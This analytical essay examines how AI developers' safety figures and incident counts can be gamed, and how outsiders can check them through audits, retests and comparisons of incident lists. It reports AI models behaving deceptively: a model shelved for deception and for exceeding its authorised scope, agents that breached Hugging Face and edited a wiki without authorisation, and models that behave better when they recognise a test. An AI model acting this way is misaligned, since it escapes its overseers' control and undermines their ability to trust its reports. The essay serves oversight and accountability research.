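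Whichever reading of the rule is right, OpenAI wrote it, interpreted it, chose the tests and judged the results. If an outside body had approved the interpretation a month earlier, that would have settled most of the argument. California's Attorney General could still rule against the company, but the office declined to say whether it was investigating.

The case also gives other developers a reason to promise less. OpenAI could have released the same model without any risk of this complaint if its framework had never mentioned safeguards against deception. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, described SB 53's requirement as adopting "a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and being honest about it. A developer that wants to avoid penalties can therefore choose a plan that promises very little. Scorecard graders, however, reward detailed promises, so a company under both pressures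 will be tempted to write a long plan that commits it to little.

### Counting kept promises

In 2025, Jennifer Wang and colleagues scored 16 companies on how well they had kept the eight voluntary commitments that AI developers made to the White House in 2023. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was a little over 50%. On the commitment to protect model weights from theft, the average was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero.

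Those zeros are hard to interpret because Wang and colleagues could score only what companies had made public, and a sensible company doesn't publish the details of its security. Some of the 11 may have had good security that they didn't describe. Promises to publish something don't have this problem, because a company that publishes nothing has broken the promise.

Companies that signed the Seoul commitments promised to publish a safety framework. According to the Future of Life Institute's evidence, seven of the nine companies it assessed signed, and five of those seven had published a framework by June 2026. Z.ai and Mistral had not, two years after signing. DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud had not published one either, but they never signed, so they broke no promise. Reviewers still gave companies without frameworks some credit for signing safety commitments, though one reviewer called these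 commitments generic.

Even a perfect record of keeping promises may mean little. If one company promises ten safeguards and delivers eight, while another promises three and delivers all three, the first has kept only 80% of its promises but has more than twice as many safeguards. The share of promises kept has the same defect as a disclosure rate, because the company controls the total. Publishing both the number of promises made and the number kept, with a description of the promises, is safer.

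Some promises also matter more than others. The institute records that Anthropic and Meta had "substantially implemented" their frameworks, while OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI were still implementing theirs. Anthropic's status, at least, came from the company's own survey response. A company could describe its framework as substantially implemented after adopting dozens of minor procedures but not the one that would delay a launch.

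### When a company stops a release

Companies' actions when safety conflicts with their commercial interests are better evidence than their written commitments, and the record since the summer index is more encouraging than the retreat on pause pledges suggests. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model showed high levels of deception and went beyond what users had asked it to do without checking with them, according to Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*. The model did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, which tested whether it stayed within its authorised scope and whether it accurately reported its actions (Kanchwala (2026), in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch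 Over Safety Concerns*).

OpenAI gave up far more by cancelling a flagship model weeks before launch than it would have by adding a paragraph to a policy. The cancellation is hard to explain as gaming, and it is some evidence against the view that every AI developer will release whatever it has built. But it came two months after the Hugging Face breach, when OpenAI had a lot of trust to win back, so it may be a weaker guide to what the company would do in a quiet year. Outsiders also don't know how far the model fell short of the required standard, or whether earlier models passed by a comfortable margin.

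On 30 November, Anthropic announced that it had delayed training its next model (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). The delay applies to pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data, and will last at least six weeks, from November to January. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, calls this "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*).

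The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates with its model that the delay postpones the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, although the group thinks this is slightly too low (Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). That is 5–7% of the 42 days announced. The effect is small partly because Anthropic's research continues during the delay, so its staff can keep finding improvements to use when training starts.

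Anthropic also announced a measure that sounds smaller, an experiment in which it will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to develop the next ones.

| Measure | Length | Median postponement in the group's model |
|---|---|---|
| Delay to one pretraining run | At least 6 weeks | 2–3 days until dangerous capabilities |
| Waiting period for every new model | 14 days each | About 2 weeks until AI can fully automate AI research, and 4 weeks until it can do nearly all white-collar work |

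The second row assumes that Anthropic keeps the waiting period throughout the coming stretch of rapid progress, which it hasn't promised to do. The two rows also measure delays to different milestones. Even with these caveats, ranking the measures by length would probably put them in the wrong order.

These estimates come from a model with wide uncertainty, and the AI Futures Project favours a much longer pause. A more basic objection to judging the six-week delay by them is that Anthropic said the delay was mainly meant to gain time to improve its alignment work and the security around its model weights. If those six weeks prevent thieves from stealing the next model, the delay was worthwhile even if it didn't postpone anything. Judging the delay by its stated purpose would require comparing Anthropic's security in November with its security in January, and no grader has access to that information.

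### The test scores behind the grades

Four of the nine indicators in the index's Current Harms domain are results on outside safety tests, including two from Stanford. Test results can be distorted too, but they look more reliable than frameworks because a company can't improve its results just by rewriting a document.

A developer can test many versions of a model and submit the one that scores highest. Suppose it has ten equally safe versions, and their scores vary by chance along a bell curve with a standard deviation of about 3 points. The highest-scoring version will on average score 4.6 points above its true level. With 27 versions, the gain is about 6 points. The insurer has the same problem when it picks the luckiest developer, but here the developer does the picking and only it knows how many versions it tried.

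Chatbot Arena is a website where users vote for the better of two models' answers. Shivalika Singh and colleagues reported in 2025 that Meta had privately tested 27 versions there before releasing its Llama 4 models. The high score Meta advertised at launch came from an experimental chat version, not the model people could download. Meta said it experiments with many custom variants. The leaderboard, now called Arena, measures popularity rather than safety, but the Future of Life Institute uses it to help decide which companies to grade.

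A subtler problem arises when a model can tell that it is being tested. Joe Needham and colleagues (2025) gave several models a mix of transcripts from tests and from real use, and measured how well each model could tell them apart, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, a leading model at the time, scored 0.83, compared with 0.92 for the human participants. Current models are much more capable, so there is little reason to think they are easier to fool.

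A model's ability to recognise tests matters if it behaves better when it recognises one. Suppose a model disobeys instructions in 10% of ordinary tasks but never when it recognises a test. If it recognises half of the tests, the measured rate is 5%. If a later version recognises 90% of them, the measured rate falls to 1%, and the developer can announce that disobedience has dropped by four-fifths, although customers would still see a rate of 10%. This can happen without anyone at the company intending it, and the engineers might be misled too. A grader who receives only the score cannot distinguish this drop from a real improvement. Knowing how often the model's written reasoning mentioned a test would help a little, though a model can recognise a test without mentioning it.

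### What banks did with their risk scores

Bank regulators have more experience with firms that know when and how they will be measured. Since the 2008 financial crisis, an international framework has scored the biggest banks on systemic importance, which is roughly how much damage their failure would do to everyone else. A bank with a higher score must fund itself with more of its shareholders' money. Regulators have calculated these scores largely from year-end figures, so a bank gains by looking smaller on 31 December.

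Under the Basel Committee's rules, a bank that scores 235 at year-end has to hold extra capital worth 1.5% of its risk-weighted assets. If it scores 225, below the cut-off at 230, it has to hold only 1%. A bank that scores 235 for most of the year can therefore shrink before year-end and grow again in January, which frees $5 billion if it has $1 trillion of such assets. This practice, known as window dressing, worried the Committee enough that in 2024 it proposed replacing most of the year-end figures with averages over the year.

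The same habit shows up with other ratios. Benjamin Munyan, an economist at the US Treasury's Office of Financial Research, found in 2015 that foreign banks cut their borrowing in one American market by an average of $170 billion at the end of every quarter. They did this to look less indebted on the day they reported, then borrowed again.

AI companies also know roughly when graders will look, since the AI Safety Index comes out every summer and winter and its survey arrives weeks before the deadline for evidence. A company could publish a new policy in May and abandon it in August. But copies of old policies remain online, so graders could check whether the company had changed or dropped the policy since the last edition and grade the company on the whole period.

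JPMorgan Chase ran into a different problem in 2012, when it changed how it measured risk. A London trading unit had built enormous positions in credit derivatives, which are bets on whether companies will repay their debts. The bank tracked the unit's risk using value at risk, an estimate of the most it should lose on 19 trading days out of 20. In January, rising risk in the unit pushed the whole bank over its $125 million limit. At the end of the month the bank approved a new model for the unit. The trades were no safer, but the estimate fell from $132 million to $66 million, according to a later US Senate investigation.

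In April the bank reported an average value at risk of $67 million for the unit in the first quarter. On 10 May it announced that it had gone back to the old model, which gave $129 million for the same quarter. The "London Whale" losses, which the press named after a trader's nickname, eventually passed $6 billion. Staff had argued that the old model overstated the risk, and some of them probably believed it. But the bank's own review found that the new model ran partly on spreadsheets that people filled by copying data by hand, and that one formula made the risk look smaller by dividing by a sum instead of an average.

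In August 2026, OpenAI was also rewriting its Preparedness Framework after its Astra model neared the "Critical" threshold for cyber capability, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). The timing could be worrying because it resembles JPMorgan's. But JPMorgan's new model made a breach disappear and let the traders carry on, whereas the company declared on 1 September, in OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, that Astra had met the threshold and needed stronger safeguards. OpenAI's new monitoring also added a computing overhead of about 20%.

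Outsiders could tell the two kinds of change apart more quickly if companies applied the old and new rules to the same model and published both results. Investors learned more from JPMorgan's two figures for one quarter, $67 million and $129 million, than they could have from either alone, but they got the second only after the losses had begun.

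## Testing published numbers for gaming

JPMorgan's investors eventually got a second official figure to compare with the first. Readers of AI companies' numbers seldom get one, so they have to work out their own. Some methods need only public data, others need a few weeks of testing, and an audit needs the developer's own files. It makes sense to start with the easiest methods, because an auditor can also use their results to decide where to look.

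### Comparing independent lists

Ecologists estimate how many fish live in a lake by catching some, marking and releasing them, and counting how many fish in a second catch have marks. This method, called capture-recapture, can also estimate the number of incidents. It requires two lists that different people compiled separately, with enough detail to tell when both describe the same incident.

In an invented example, a developer lists 40 incidents in a year, outsiders list 30, and 12 appear on both lists. The developer therefore listed 12 of the 30 incidents that outsiders found, or 40%. If it was just as likely to list the incidents outsiders missed, its 40 incidents are 40% of the total, which is

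40 × 30 / 12 = 100

The two lists contain 58 different incidents, so the estimate implies another 42 that are on neither list. Chance can shift the estimate a lot because only 12 incidents appear on both lists. A rough 95% margin of error runs from 65 to 130 incidents, so the developer may have reported anywhere from 31% to 62% of the total.

A bigger problem is that some incidents are much more conspicuous than others. Both lists will probably include an agent taking a hospital's website offline, but both may miss one quietly corrupting a spreadsheet. In the table, the lists have the same totals as before, but most incidents are obscure.

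| Incidents | True number | Developer's list | Outsiders' list | On both | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conspicuous | 40 | 22 | 20 | 11 | 40 |
| Obscure | 180 | 18 | 10 | 1 | 180 |
| All together | 220 | 40 | 30 | 12 | 100 |

The developer reported only 18% of its incidents (40 of 220), not 40%. Conspicuous incidents accounted for 11 of the 12 matches, which made both lists look more complete than they were. Estimating the two groups separately gives the right answer here, but a real analyst couldn't put much trust in the estimate of 180 because it rests on only one match among the obscure incidents.

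A developer can also create matches by confirming incidents that outsiders have already published. OpenAI acknowledged some of its agents' incidents only after third parties had reported them, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI’s Rogue Agents Probed Hugging Face for Weaknesses* (2026). If 6 of the 12 shared incidents got onto the developer's list this way, the analyst should remove them from that list, which leaves 34 incidents and 6 matches. The estimate then rises to 34 × 30 / 6 = 170.

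Other errors make the estimate too high. Journalists prefer incidents that a company hasn't admitted, which reduces the overlap. The overlap also looks smaller if the checker doesn't notice that two differently worded entries describe the same event. Missing 2 of the 12 matches would raise the estimate from 100 to 120.

The best outside lists come from people who search without the developer's help. The Next Web describes how Sydney Von Arx, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Nightingale, and Cormac Slade Byrd, a former trader, found more than 15,000 edits by OpenAI's agents on the German wiki. They were searching the web for signs of unauthorised agents, with no tip-off and no access to OpenAI's systems. The method can only estimate incidents that could have reached both lists. An analyst would need another source, such as insurance claims, to include incidents inside customers' private networks.

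### Looking for bunching at deadlines

If a developer has 30 days to fix each fault, an unusual number of fixes may finish on days 28 to 30. Checking for this requires the dates of individual cases, since an average hides the pattern. The analyst uses the smooth pattern further from the deadline to estimate how many fixes to expect on each day near it, then compares that estimate with the actual number.

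| Days to close | Fixes expected | Fixes observed |
|---|---|---|
| 25–27 | 24 | 24 |
| 28–30 | 21 | 48 |
| 31–33 | 18 | 4 |
| 34–36 | 15 | 2 |

In this invented case, 27 more fixes than expected finished just before the deadline, and 27 fewer finished just after it. The deadline seems to have led to 27 fixes being finished earlier, or at least recorded as finished earlier.

A spike like this doesn't prove that anyone falsified a date. Marathon times bunch just under four hours because runners speed up to beat the round number, and the spike at the English hospitals' four-hour target came at least partly from faster work. Engineers may have worked late to finish the 27 fixes, but they may also have shipped cosmetic fixes or written down the wrong date.

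Retests can separate real fixes from cosmetic ones. Suppose one in seven of the fixes finished before day 28 fails a retest, but 21 of the 48 fixes in the spike fail. At the usual rate, 3 of the 21 fixes expected on those days would fail. The other 18 failures would then be among the 27 extra fixes, a failure rate of two-thirds. To detect false dates, the analyst needs a record kept by someone else, such as the emails of the person who reported the fault.

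Spikes often have innocent causes too. A company that releases updates every four weeks will finish many fixes on day 28 even if it has no deadline. If the deadline moves to 45 days and the spike moves with it, the release schedule doesn't explain the spike. When there are few fixes, a spike can also occur by chance. A developer that averages three fixes just before a deadline will finish six or more about one time in twelve.

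The same comparison works for damage estimates just below a reporting threshold, or for test scores just below a level that would require stricter safeguards. It can't catch a developer that subtracts ten days from every case, because that shifts the whole pattern without creating a spike.

### Ratios that should move together

A company can easily leave out near misses, which are events that could have caused harm but didn't. Serious incidents are hard to hide because somebody outside the company usually gets hurt or loses money. An analyst with a few years of both counts can therefore check whether near misses have fallen much faster than serious incidents.

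Suppose a developer records 120 near misses and 6 serious incidents in one year, then 30 near misses and 6 serious incidents in the next. If its systems had become four times less likely to cause either kind of event, it would have expected 1 or 2 serious incidents in the second year. The chance of 6 or more would be less than 1 in 200, so something else probably happened. Staff may have stopped filing reports, or managers may have narrowed the definition of a near miss. The developer may also have prevented many minor problems without fixing the causes of serious ones, which would be a real improvement, but a smaller one than the near-miss count suggests.

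There is no correct ratio to compare a developer's ratio with. In 1931 Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an insurance company, claimed that workplaces had 300 accidents without injury and 29 minor injuries for every major injury. Safety researchers have since disputed both his data and the idea that one ratio fits every workplace. A developer's own past ratios are a better comparison, provided it hasn't changed its definitions.

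Reports should also rise with use. If use of a product triples and the number of reports stays at 60, the number of reports per use has fallen by two-thirds. Either the product improved or reporting got harder, and complaints on forums the developer doesn't run may help show which.

The developer usually chooses the measure of use by which incidents are divided, which gives it another way to improve the figure. Suppose a new model processes ten times as much text to do the same task. Incidents per task stay the same, but incidents per word processed fall by 90%. Reported incidents per completed task would be a better measure, although tasks also change as customers give agents longer and riskier work.

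### Retesting closed fixes

The checks so far use figures the developer has published. Retesting produces new evidence, but it requires a list of closed cases, access to the current system, and someone who can write new examples of the same fault.

The testers should choose the cases at random, since a developer asked for examples will offer its best work. If they retest 20 of 60 closed cases and 6 fail, the estimated failure rate is 30%, with a confidence interval of about 12% to 54%. That range is wide, but it is enough to discredit a claim that 95% of fixes last.

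AI models don't always give the same answer to the same prompt, so one test without the fault is weak evidence that the fault is gone. If a reworded prompt still triggers the fault 10% of the time, testers need 22 attempts for a 90% chance of seeing it at least once.

Testers also have to keep writing new examples. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026), which proposes a method for auditing models that may recognise a test, warns that developers can tune a model to the known tests while it stays unreliable elsewhere. The paper recommends refreshing the tests and keeping some secret, but acknowledges that this only narrows the gap in reliability between known tests and other situations.

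Testers can make a developer look worse than it is by treating any new fault as a failed repair. They can guard against this by trying each new example on the version in use before the fix. If the example doesn't trigger the fault there, it is probably testing something else. This check requires access to old versions, which only the developer can grant for most hosted models.

### Submitting known flaws

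To find where reports disappear, an outsider who already knows about a flaw can report it through the ordinary channel and check whether it appears in the statistics. For example, testers could report 25 real flaws from ordinary accounts over several months.

| Stage | Flaws remaining | Share that got through the stage |
|---|---|---|
| Submitted | 25 | – |
| Acknowledged | 20 | 80% |
| Classed as incidents | 12 | 60% |
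| Included in the published count | 9 | 75% |

Only 36% of the reports were included in the published count, and the biggest loss came when staff decided which ones to class as incidents. If other people's reports were included at the same rate, a published count of 60 represents about 167 reports. To trace individual flaws through to the count, testers need a published list of cases or an auditor who can look them up. A single anonymised total, such as California's annual report may provide, isn't enough.

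An auditor can also plant flaws inside the company to find out how much its monitoring misses. In the 1970s, Harlan Mills of IBM proposed planting errors in software to measure how well testers find them. If testers find 15 of 20 planted errors and 45 genuine ones, they are catching about three-quarters of the errors, so the program probably had about 60 genuine errors.

American airports show why published numbers are worth testing. Security screeners found a record 2,653 guns in carry-on bags in 2015, but that count couldn't show how many guns they missed. In June of that year, ABC News reported that undercover government testers had gotten mock explosives or banned weapons past screeners in 67 of 70 attempts.

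Planted flaws tend to be easier to spot than natural ones, because testers can only plant flaws they think of. Staff may also recognise the testers' accounts and handle their reports with unusual care. Invented reports would waste the time of staff who already have too many real ones, so outsiders should report real flaws.

Testers take some risk too, because a developer can suspend their accounts or sue them. Brundage and colleagues recommend protecting researchers and auditors who test in good faith and disclose responsibly, and note that developers could promise this protection in their terms of service without waiting for a law.

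### Auditing the records

Everything so far depends on what outsiders can see. An auditor with access to the logs can examine the events that never became incidents.

To find incidents that the developer left out of its published count, an auditor has to draw events from the complete log and check which ones were counted. Tracing published incidents back to the logs only shows whether they happened as described. If the developer misclassified 5% of the events in a large log, a random sample of 60 has about a 95% chance of including at least one of them. If it misclassified 1%, the auditor needs a sample of about 300 for the same chance.

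The more an auditor has to rely on the company's word, the less the audit can establish. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels so that readers can tell how much the auditor relied on it. They say their cost estimates are very uncertain.

| Level | Usual length | What the auditor can use | What the auditor can still miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Limited | A few weeks to a few months | Access to test a model, a few internal documents | Any deliberate concealment, gaps between paper and practice | $300,000–600,000 |
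| 2. Moderate | Months | Samples of logs, past incidents, interviews with staff | Problems outside the samples, sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| 3. High | Several years | Any system, process or decision | Extremely sophisticated deception | Several million dollars a year |
| 4. Very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs, short-notice inspections | Completely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

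An auditor at the lowest level takes most company statements at face value, and could easily have accepted the Dallas air traffic facility's "100% compliance". Audits normally include logs and past incidents only from the second level up, so checking an incident count requires at least that level. But auditors at the second level still assume the company isn't actively deceiving them.

In January, Brundage and colleagues recommended the first level for all frontier developers, and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced. They thought the third might become possible in early 2027 with heavy investment from companies and others. A reader who sees "independently audited" beside a number should ask which level the auditor reached.

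Brundage and colleagues also warn that audits are subject to Goodhart's law. If regulators turn an audit into a fixed checklist, companies will satisfy the checklist. They propose keeping the goals fixed and letting the methods change. Companies would promise not to train their models on auditors' private tests, and auditors could plant marked items in those tests to detect cheating. However, flexible methods give a company a reason to shop for a lenient auditor, so Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be paid in new ways that reduce this incentive.

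An audit also needs surviving records. LaRoche (2026), in *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws*, argues that the laws in California, New York and Illinois require developers to report incidents but don't specify what investigation must follow or what evidence they must keep. Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) likewise found that SB 53 requires neither independent audits nor traceable records. A request to preserve internal documents, like the one several state attorneys general made to OpenAI after the Hugging Face breach (Axios, *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*), can't recover anything a company has already deleted.

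Illinois requires an annual independent audit. StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) reported that California's governor signed laws in September that create a framework for independent verification organisations and a state registry of AI auditors. California has until January 2028 to certify the organisations, according to The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026). The state's first annual incident report may well therefore appear before any of them are ready.

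SB 53 relies on government bodies to verify what companies claim. In *Trust but Verify*, Singer, Bateman and colleagues urge California to strengthen the network of organisations that can evaluate AI systems. They expect the state's early choices, including how it sorts incident reports, to shape how it manages risk for years.

### Six days at OpenAI

The most detailed outside look so far at an AI developer's incident records followed the Hugging Face breach. Two METR staff members and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, another AI safety group, worked at OpenAI's offices for six days. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) describe the terms of the investigation unusually openly in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*.

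OpenAI chose the period, 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the data came from 7 July or later. The two sides agreed on seven questions, one of which OpenAI had asked to add. The questions did not cover whether the company's safeguards worked, whether the agents' behaviour was part of a wider pattern, or how well OpenAI had handled its own investigation. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report except a general description of the terms. Wijk and colleagues say OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they noted it.

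On 27 June a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity by its agents, and staff on call decided that the test could continue, Axios reported from OpenAI's account. The investigators couldn't establish whether the staff had made a reasonable decision or ignored an obvious warning, which is one of the most interesting questions about correctability. Although the alert fell within the agreed period, they had almost no data from June, and judging safeguards wasn't part of their task.

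The investigators had planned to spend only two days at OpenAI, but the extra time gave them many more transcripts of agents' activity. During their first two visits they worked from about 285, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. On the third they received 1,196 from a broader search, including some they already had.

They then checked whether the collection was complete. They drew 100 random messages from a separate record of what the agents had written to each other, and looked in the collection for the agent responsible for each one. They concluded that agents in the collection accounted for well over 95% of the relevant messages. This resembles the comparison of two lists, except that OpenAI supplied both the collection and the record. OpenAI also estimated how much of the agents' communication the record covered, and the investigators didn't examine that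 estimate carefully.

Wijk and colleagues took no payment from OpenAI, but they used about $400,000 worth of its AI services for free. That amount alone is within the range Brundage and colleagues estimate for an entire first-level audit. The model they used, GPT-5.6 Sol, had taken part in the breach. It produced more than a thousand pages of analysis, far too much for three people to check, and they admit they can't rule out that it lied to them. Perrigo (2026), in *OpenAI’s Models Went Rogue. Investigating Them Required More AI*, points out the same weakness. Wijk and colleagues couldn't have read so much material themselves in six days, so they had little alternative, but also using another company's model would have been a useful check.

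METR thanked OpenAI and called the arrangement "an excellent precedent". In its own report, published the same day, OpenAI acknowledged that some early signals could have led to a faster response. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, points out that OpenAI's report did not include the instructions staff had given the agents. One online critic called the terms extremely restrictive and objected to OpenAI taking credit for an independent investigation. The critic wanted a neutral body to have the access and editorial freedom that American crash investigators have.

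In September, an independent researcher, Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller, found signs that OpenAI's agents had taken over two Hugging Face accounts and probed the site as early as 13 May. That was six weeks before the period OpenAI had chosen for the investigation, so even a thorough investigation would have missed it. OpenAI replied that its report had already disclosed the 13 May event, but according to Claims Journal, researchers thought the probing went beyond what OpenAI had described. Neither the researchers nor OpenAI found evidence that the probing was part of the July breach.

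On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four independent assessors who will work inside the company. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged in September. To check an incident count, the assessors would need to see the events that OpenAI decided not to count and be free to choose which dates to examine.

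### What a failed check permits

An honest developer can fail any of these checks. Suppose 20 out of 100 developers game their figures, which is within the range that Bevan and Hood reported for English health care. Suppose also that a check catches 80% of the gamers but wrongly flags 20% of the honest developers. Then 16 gamers and 16 honest developers fail it, so the chance that a developer is gaming rises from 20% to 50% if it fails the check and drops to about 6% if it passes.

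If the developer also fails a second, unrelated check of the same quality, the chance rises to 80%. But failures are often related. For example, a new definition of an incident can both lower the count and distort the ratio of near misses to serious incidents. Running many checks also makes a false alarm more likely. An honest developer that faces six unrelated checks, each with a 20% false-alarm rate, has a 74% chance of failing at least one. Analysts should therefore decide which checks to run before they see the data, and publish the passes along with the failures.

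Even a definite failure on one of these tests doesn't establish the motive. Outsiders have found several episodes involving OpenAI's agents that they believed the company hadn't fully disclosed. In the RubyGems case, OpenAI's employees learned that its agents were responsible only after outsiders had found the activity, two people familiar with the matter told Reuters. In the wiki case, officials had known for weeks and hadn't made it public. OpenAI says it had already disclosed the May probing. Comparing the company's list of incidents with outsiders' lists could make all three look like the same omission.

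A failed check therefore justifies saying that the number doesn't support the developer's claim, and asking for the underlying records. Accusing someone of falsification requires evidence of what people knew, such as the warnings FAA investigators had given the managers at Dallas. If a developer refuses access without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues say auditors should draw an adverse inference. A reader could reasonably do the same with the developer that listed 40 incidents, using the estimate of 100 until the records show otherwise.

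## Choosing what to publish and how to word it

Retests and audits catch gaming after it has happened, but the people who design a measure can prevent some of it. They first have to decide whether to name the companies, and more than thirty years of evidence from heart surgery bears on that decision.

### What report cards did to heart surgery

In December 1990 New York State began publishing each hospital's death rate for bypass patients, and from 1992 it also published each surgeon's. Statisticians adjusted the rates for how ill the patients were. Edward Hannan and colleagues reported in 1994 that the adjusted rate had fallen by 41% in three years, from 4.17% to 2.45%. The unadjusted rate fell by only 21%, from 3.52% to 2.78%.

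The adjusted rate fell further because hospitals, which supplied the data on illness, reported sicker patients. Jesse Green and Neil Wintfeld found in 1995 that the share of patients recorded as having chronic lung disease had risen from 6.9% to 17.4% in two years. Hospitals may have been missing the disease before, but each recorded case also made their results look better.

*Is More Information Better?* (Dranove, Kessler and colleagues, 2003) tested whether surgeons were also choosing healthier patients. Surgeons can influence who gets a bypass but not who has a heart attack, so the study followed both groups. It used insurance records for almost a million elderly bypass patients and 1.8 million elderly heart-attack patients from 1987 to 1994. It compared changes in New York and Pennsylvania, which had report cards for bypass surgery, with changes in other states. It judged how ill patients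 were beforehand from their hospital spending in the previous year.

| Group | Outcome | Estimated effect of report cards |
|---|---|---|
| Bypass patients | Hospital spending in the year before | 4–5% lower |
| Bypass patients | Deaths within a year | About 1 percentage point lower |
| All heart-attack patients | Deaths within a year | 0.45 points higher, on a base of 33% (statistically marginal) |
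| Heart-attack patients who had been in hospital the year before | Readmission with heart failure | About 2 points higher |

The published death rate improved because surgeons operated on healthier people. Heart-attack patients as a group did no better, and the sicker ones did worse. In a survey that Dranove and colleagues cite, 63% of heart surgeons said that report cards had led them to accept only healthier candidates.

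Publication also did some good. Teaching hospitals in the two states took on more of the sickest patients, who probably had the most to gain from being treated there. The study also covers at most the first four years, which is too short for bad surgeons to stop doing bypass operations or for others to improve much.

Later studies are more favourable to report cards. Ben Bridgewater and colleagues (2007) examined 25,730 bypass operations in north-west England and found that deaths fell after publication while surgeons took on more high-risk patients. Jonathan Kolstad (2013) found that Pennsylvania surgeons responded about four times as strongly to learning how they compared with their peers as to the effect on their income. Other programmes seem to have had little effect. *The impact of Public Reporting on clinical outcomes* summarises a study which found that deaths in Cleveland fell no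 faster than in the rest of the state. *Public Reporting in Cardiothoracic Surgery*, a 2026 review by Leivaditis, Mulita and colleagues, finds modest improvements in some outcomes, along with signs that surgeons avoid risky cases.

So publishing surgeons' names doesn't always make them avoid sick patients, but the death rate among patients they operate on can't show whether they do. Dranove and colleagues suggest reporting on everyone with an illness instead of everyone who had an operation. The study found no robust evidence of selection in California and Wisconsin, which did report by illness. That is only mildly encouraging, because those states used cruder data that may have had little influence on doctors.

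### Avoiding risky users and hard tests

An AI developer can avoid difficult cases too. In an invented example, its agents carry out 900,000 ordinary tasks a year, with 10 incidents per million tasks, and 100,000 risky tasks, with 200 per million. That makes 29 incidents in a million tasks. If the developer turns away half the risky work, it has 19 incidents in 950,000 tasks, or 20 per million. Its incident rate has fallen by almost a third, though its systems are no safer. If the customers it turned away go to a rival with 400 incidents per million risky tasks, the same million tasks now lead to 39 incidents instead of 29.

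The comparison with surgery has limits, because a heart-attack patient needs treatment from somebody, whereas some risky uses of AI shouldn't happen at all. A developer that refuses those uses makes the world safer. Readers can't tell from the number of refusals whether they were of this kind, so it helps to know what the refused customers wanted and where they went.

Skipping a hard test can't be excused this way, because the flaw stays in the model and nobody learns of it. Statisticians can also estimate surgical risk from thousands of similar patients. AI has no comparable data yet, so a "risk-adjusted" incident rate would mostly reflect how the developer describes its customers. It is safer to publish separate rates for broad types of use, along with the number of requests refused and the required tests not run.

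### Named, anonymous or confidential

British heart surgeons tried a compromise in 2003. Their professional society listed surgeons by name but said only whether each met its standard, which was to fall within the 99.99% confidence interval around the national average. The standard was lenient. At an average death rate of 2%, a surgeon would lose 4 patients in 200 operations, but one who lost 11 would still pass. *Factors which influence the cardiac surgeon's decision not to operate on patients* reports that the Guardian then used freedom-of-information law to obtain and publish figures for individual surgeons.

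A promise of confidentiality must be backed by law, as ARI's *Establishing an AI Incident Reporting Database* (2025) argues for AI incidents. It adds that reporting forms should allow as much information as possible but require as little as possible. California's SB 53 already exempts incident reports from public records requests.

| What to publish | What speaks for it | What speaks against it |
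|---|---|---|
| Named public figures | Customers can choose, and developers see how they compare | The strongest incentive to avoid hard cases and narrow definitions |
| Anonymous totals | They show broad trends without exposing anyone | Careful developers get no credit, and outsiders can't check the totals |
| Confidential reports to a regulator | Developers can share near misses and details that would help attackers | The public has to trust a regulator that may itself want good news |
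| A hybrid | Each kind of information can go where it is most useful | More work, and developers can steer events into the quieter channel |

Customers may use named figures less than publishers hope. *Professional autonomy and surveillance* notes that patients generally don't use published results to choose a doctor. But Kolstad's results suggest that surgeons who learn that their colleagues do better may improve anyway. It is unclear whether private feedback would work as well, since those surgeons knew the public could see their results. Healthcare Economist's *Do surgeons strategically select patients to improve scores* (2012) reads the evidence as showing that only public report cards improve quality or lead surgeons to select patients.

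Wei and Heim (2026), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, studied reporting in nine American industries, from dams and pesticides to nuclear power. They sort the choices into seven dimensions:

- whether the goal is to learn from incidents or to hold someone accountable
- who reports, and to whom
- whether reports concern safety, security or rights
- whether they cover hazards, near misses or only actual harm
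- whether reporting is mandatory
- who can learn the reporter's identity
- what happens after a report arrives

A reporting system's goal largely determines the rest of its design. Reporting systems meant for both learning and punishment are rare, because people who fear a fine won't volunteer what they know. In most of the industries Wei and Heim examined, companies must report serious harm to a regulator, while voluntary reports often go to a body that can't punish anyone.

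Confidentiality alone doesn't bring in reports. NASA's confidential reporting system for aviation has received over 2 million, but only 23 of about 800 American railroads joined a system modeled on it, which NASA also ran. Wei and Heim doubt that aviation is the right model for AI, where companies compete hard over secrets and have almost no unions to help run such a system.

Mandatory reports to a regulator can work. One study found that complaints of identity theft fell by about 10% after states made companies report data breaches to the attorney general. This evidence is unusually good because the complaints came from consumers, not from the companies doing the reporting.

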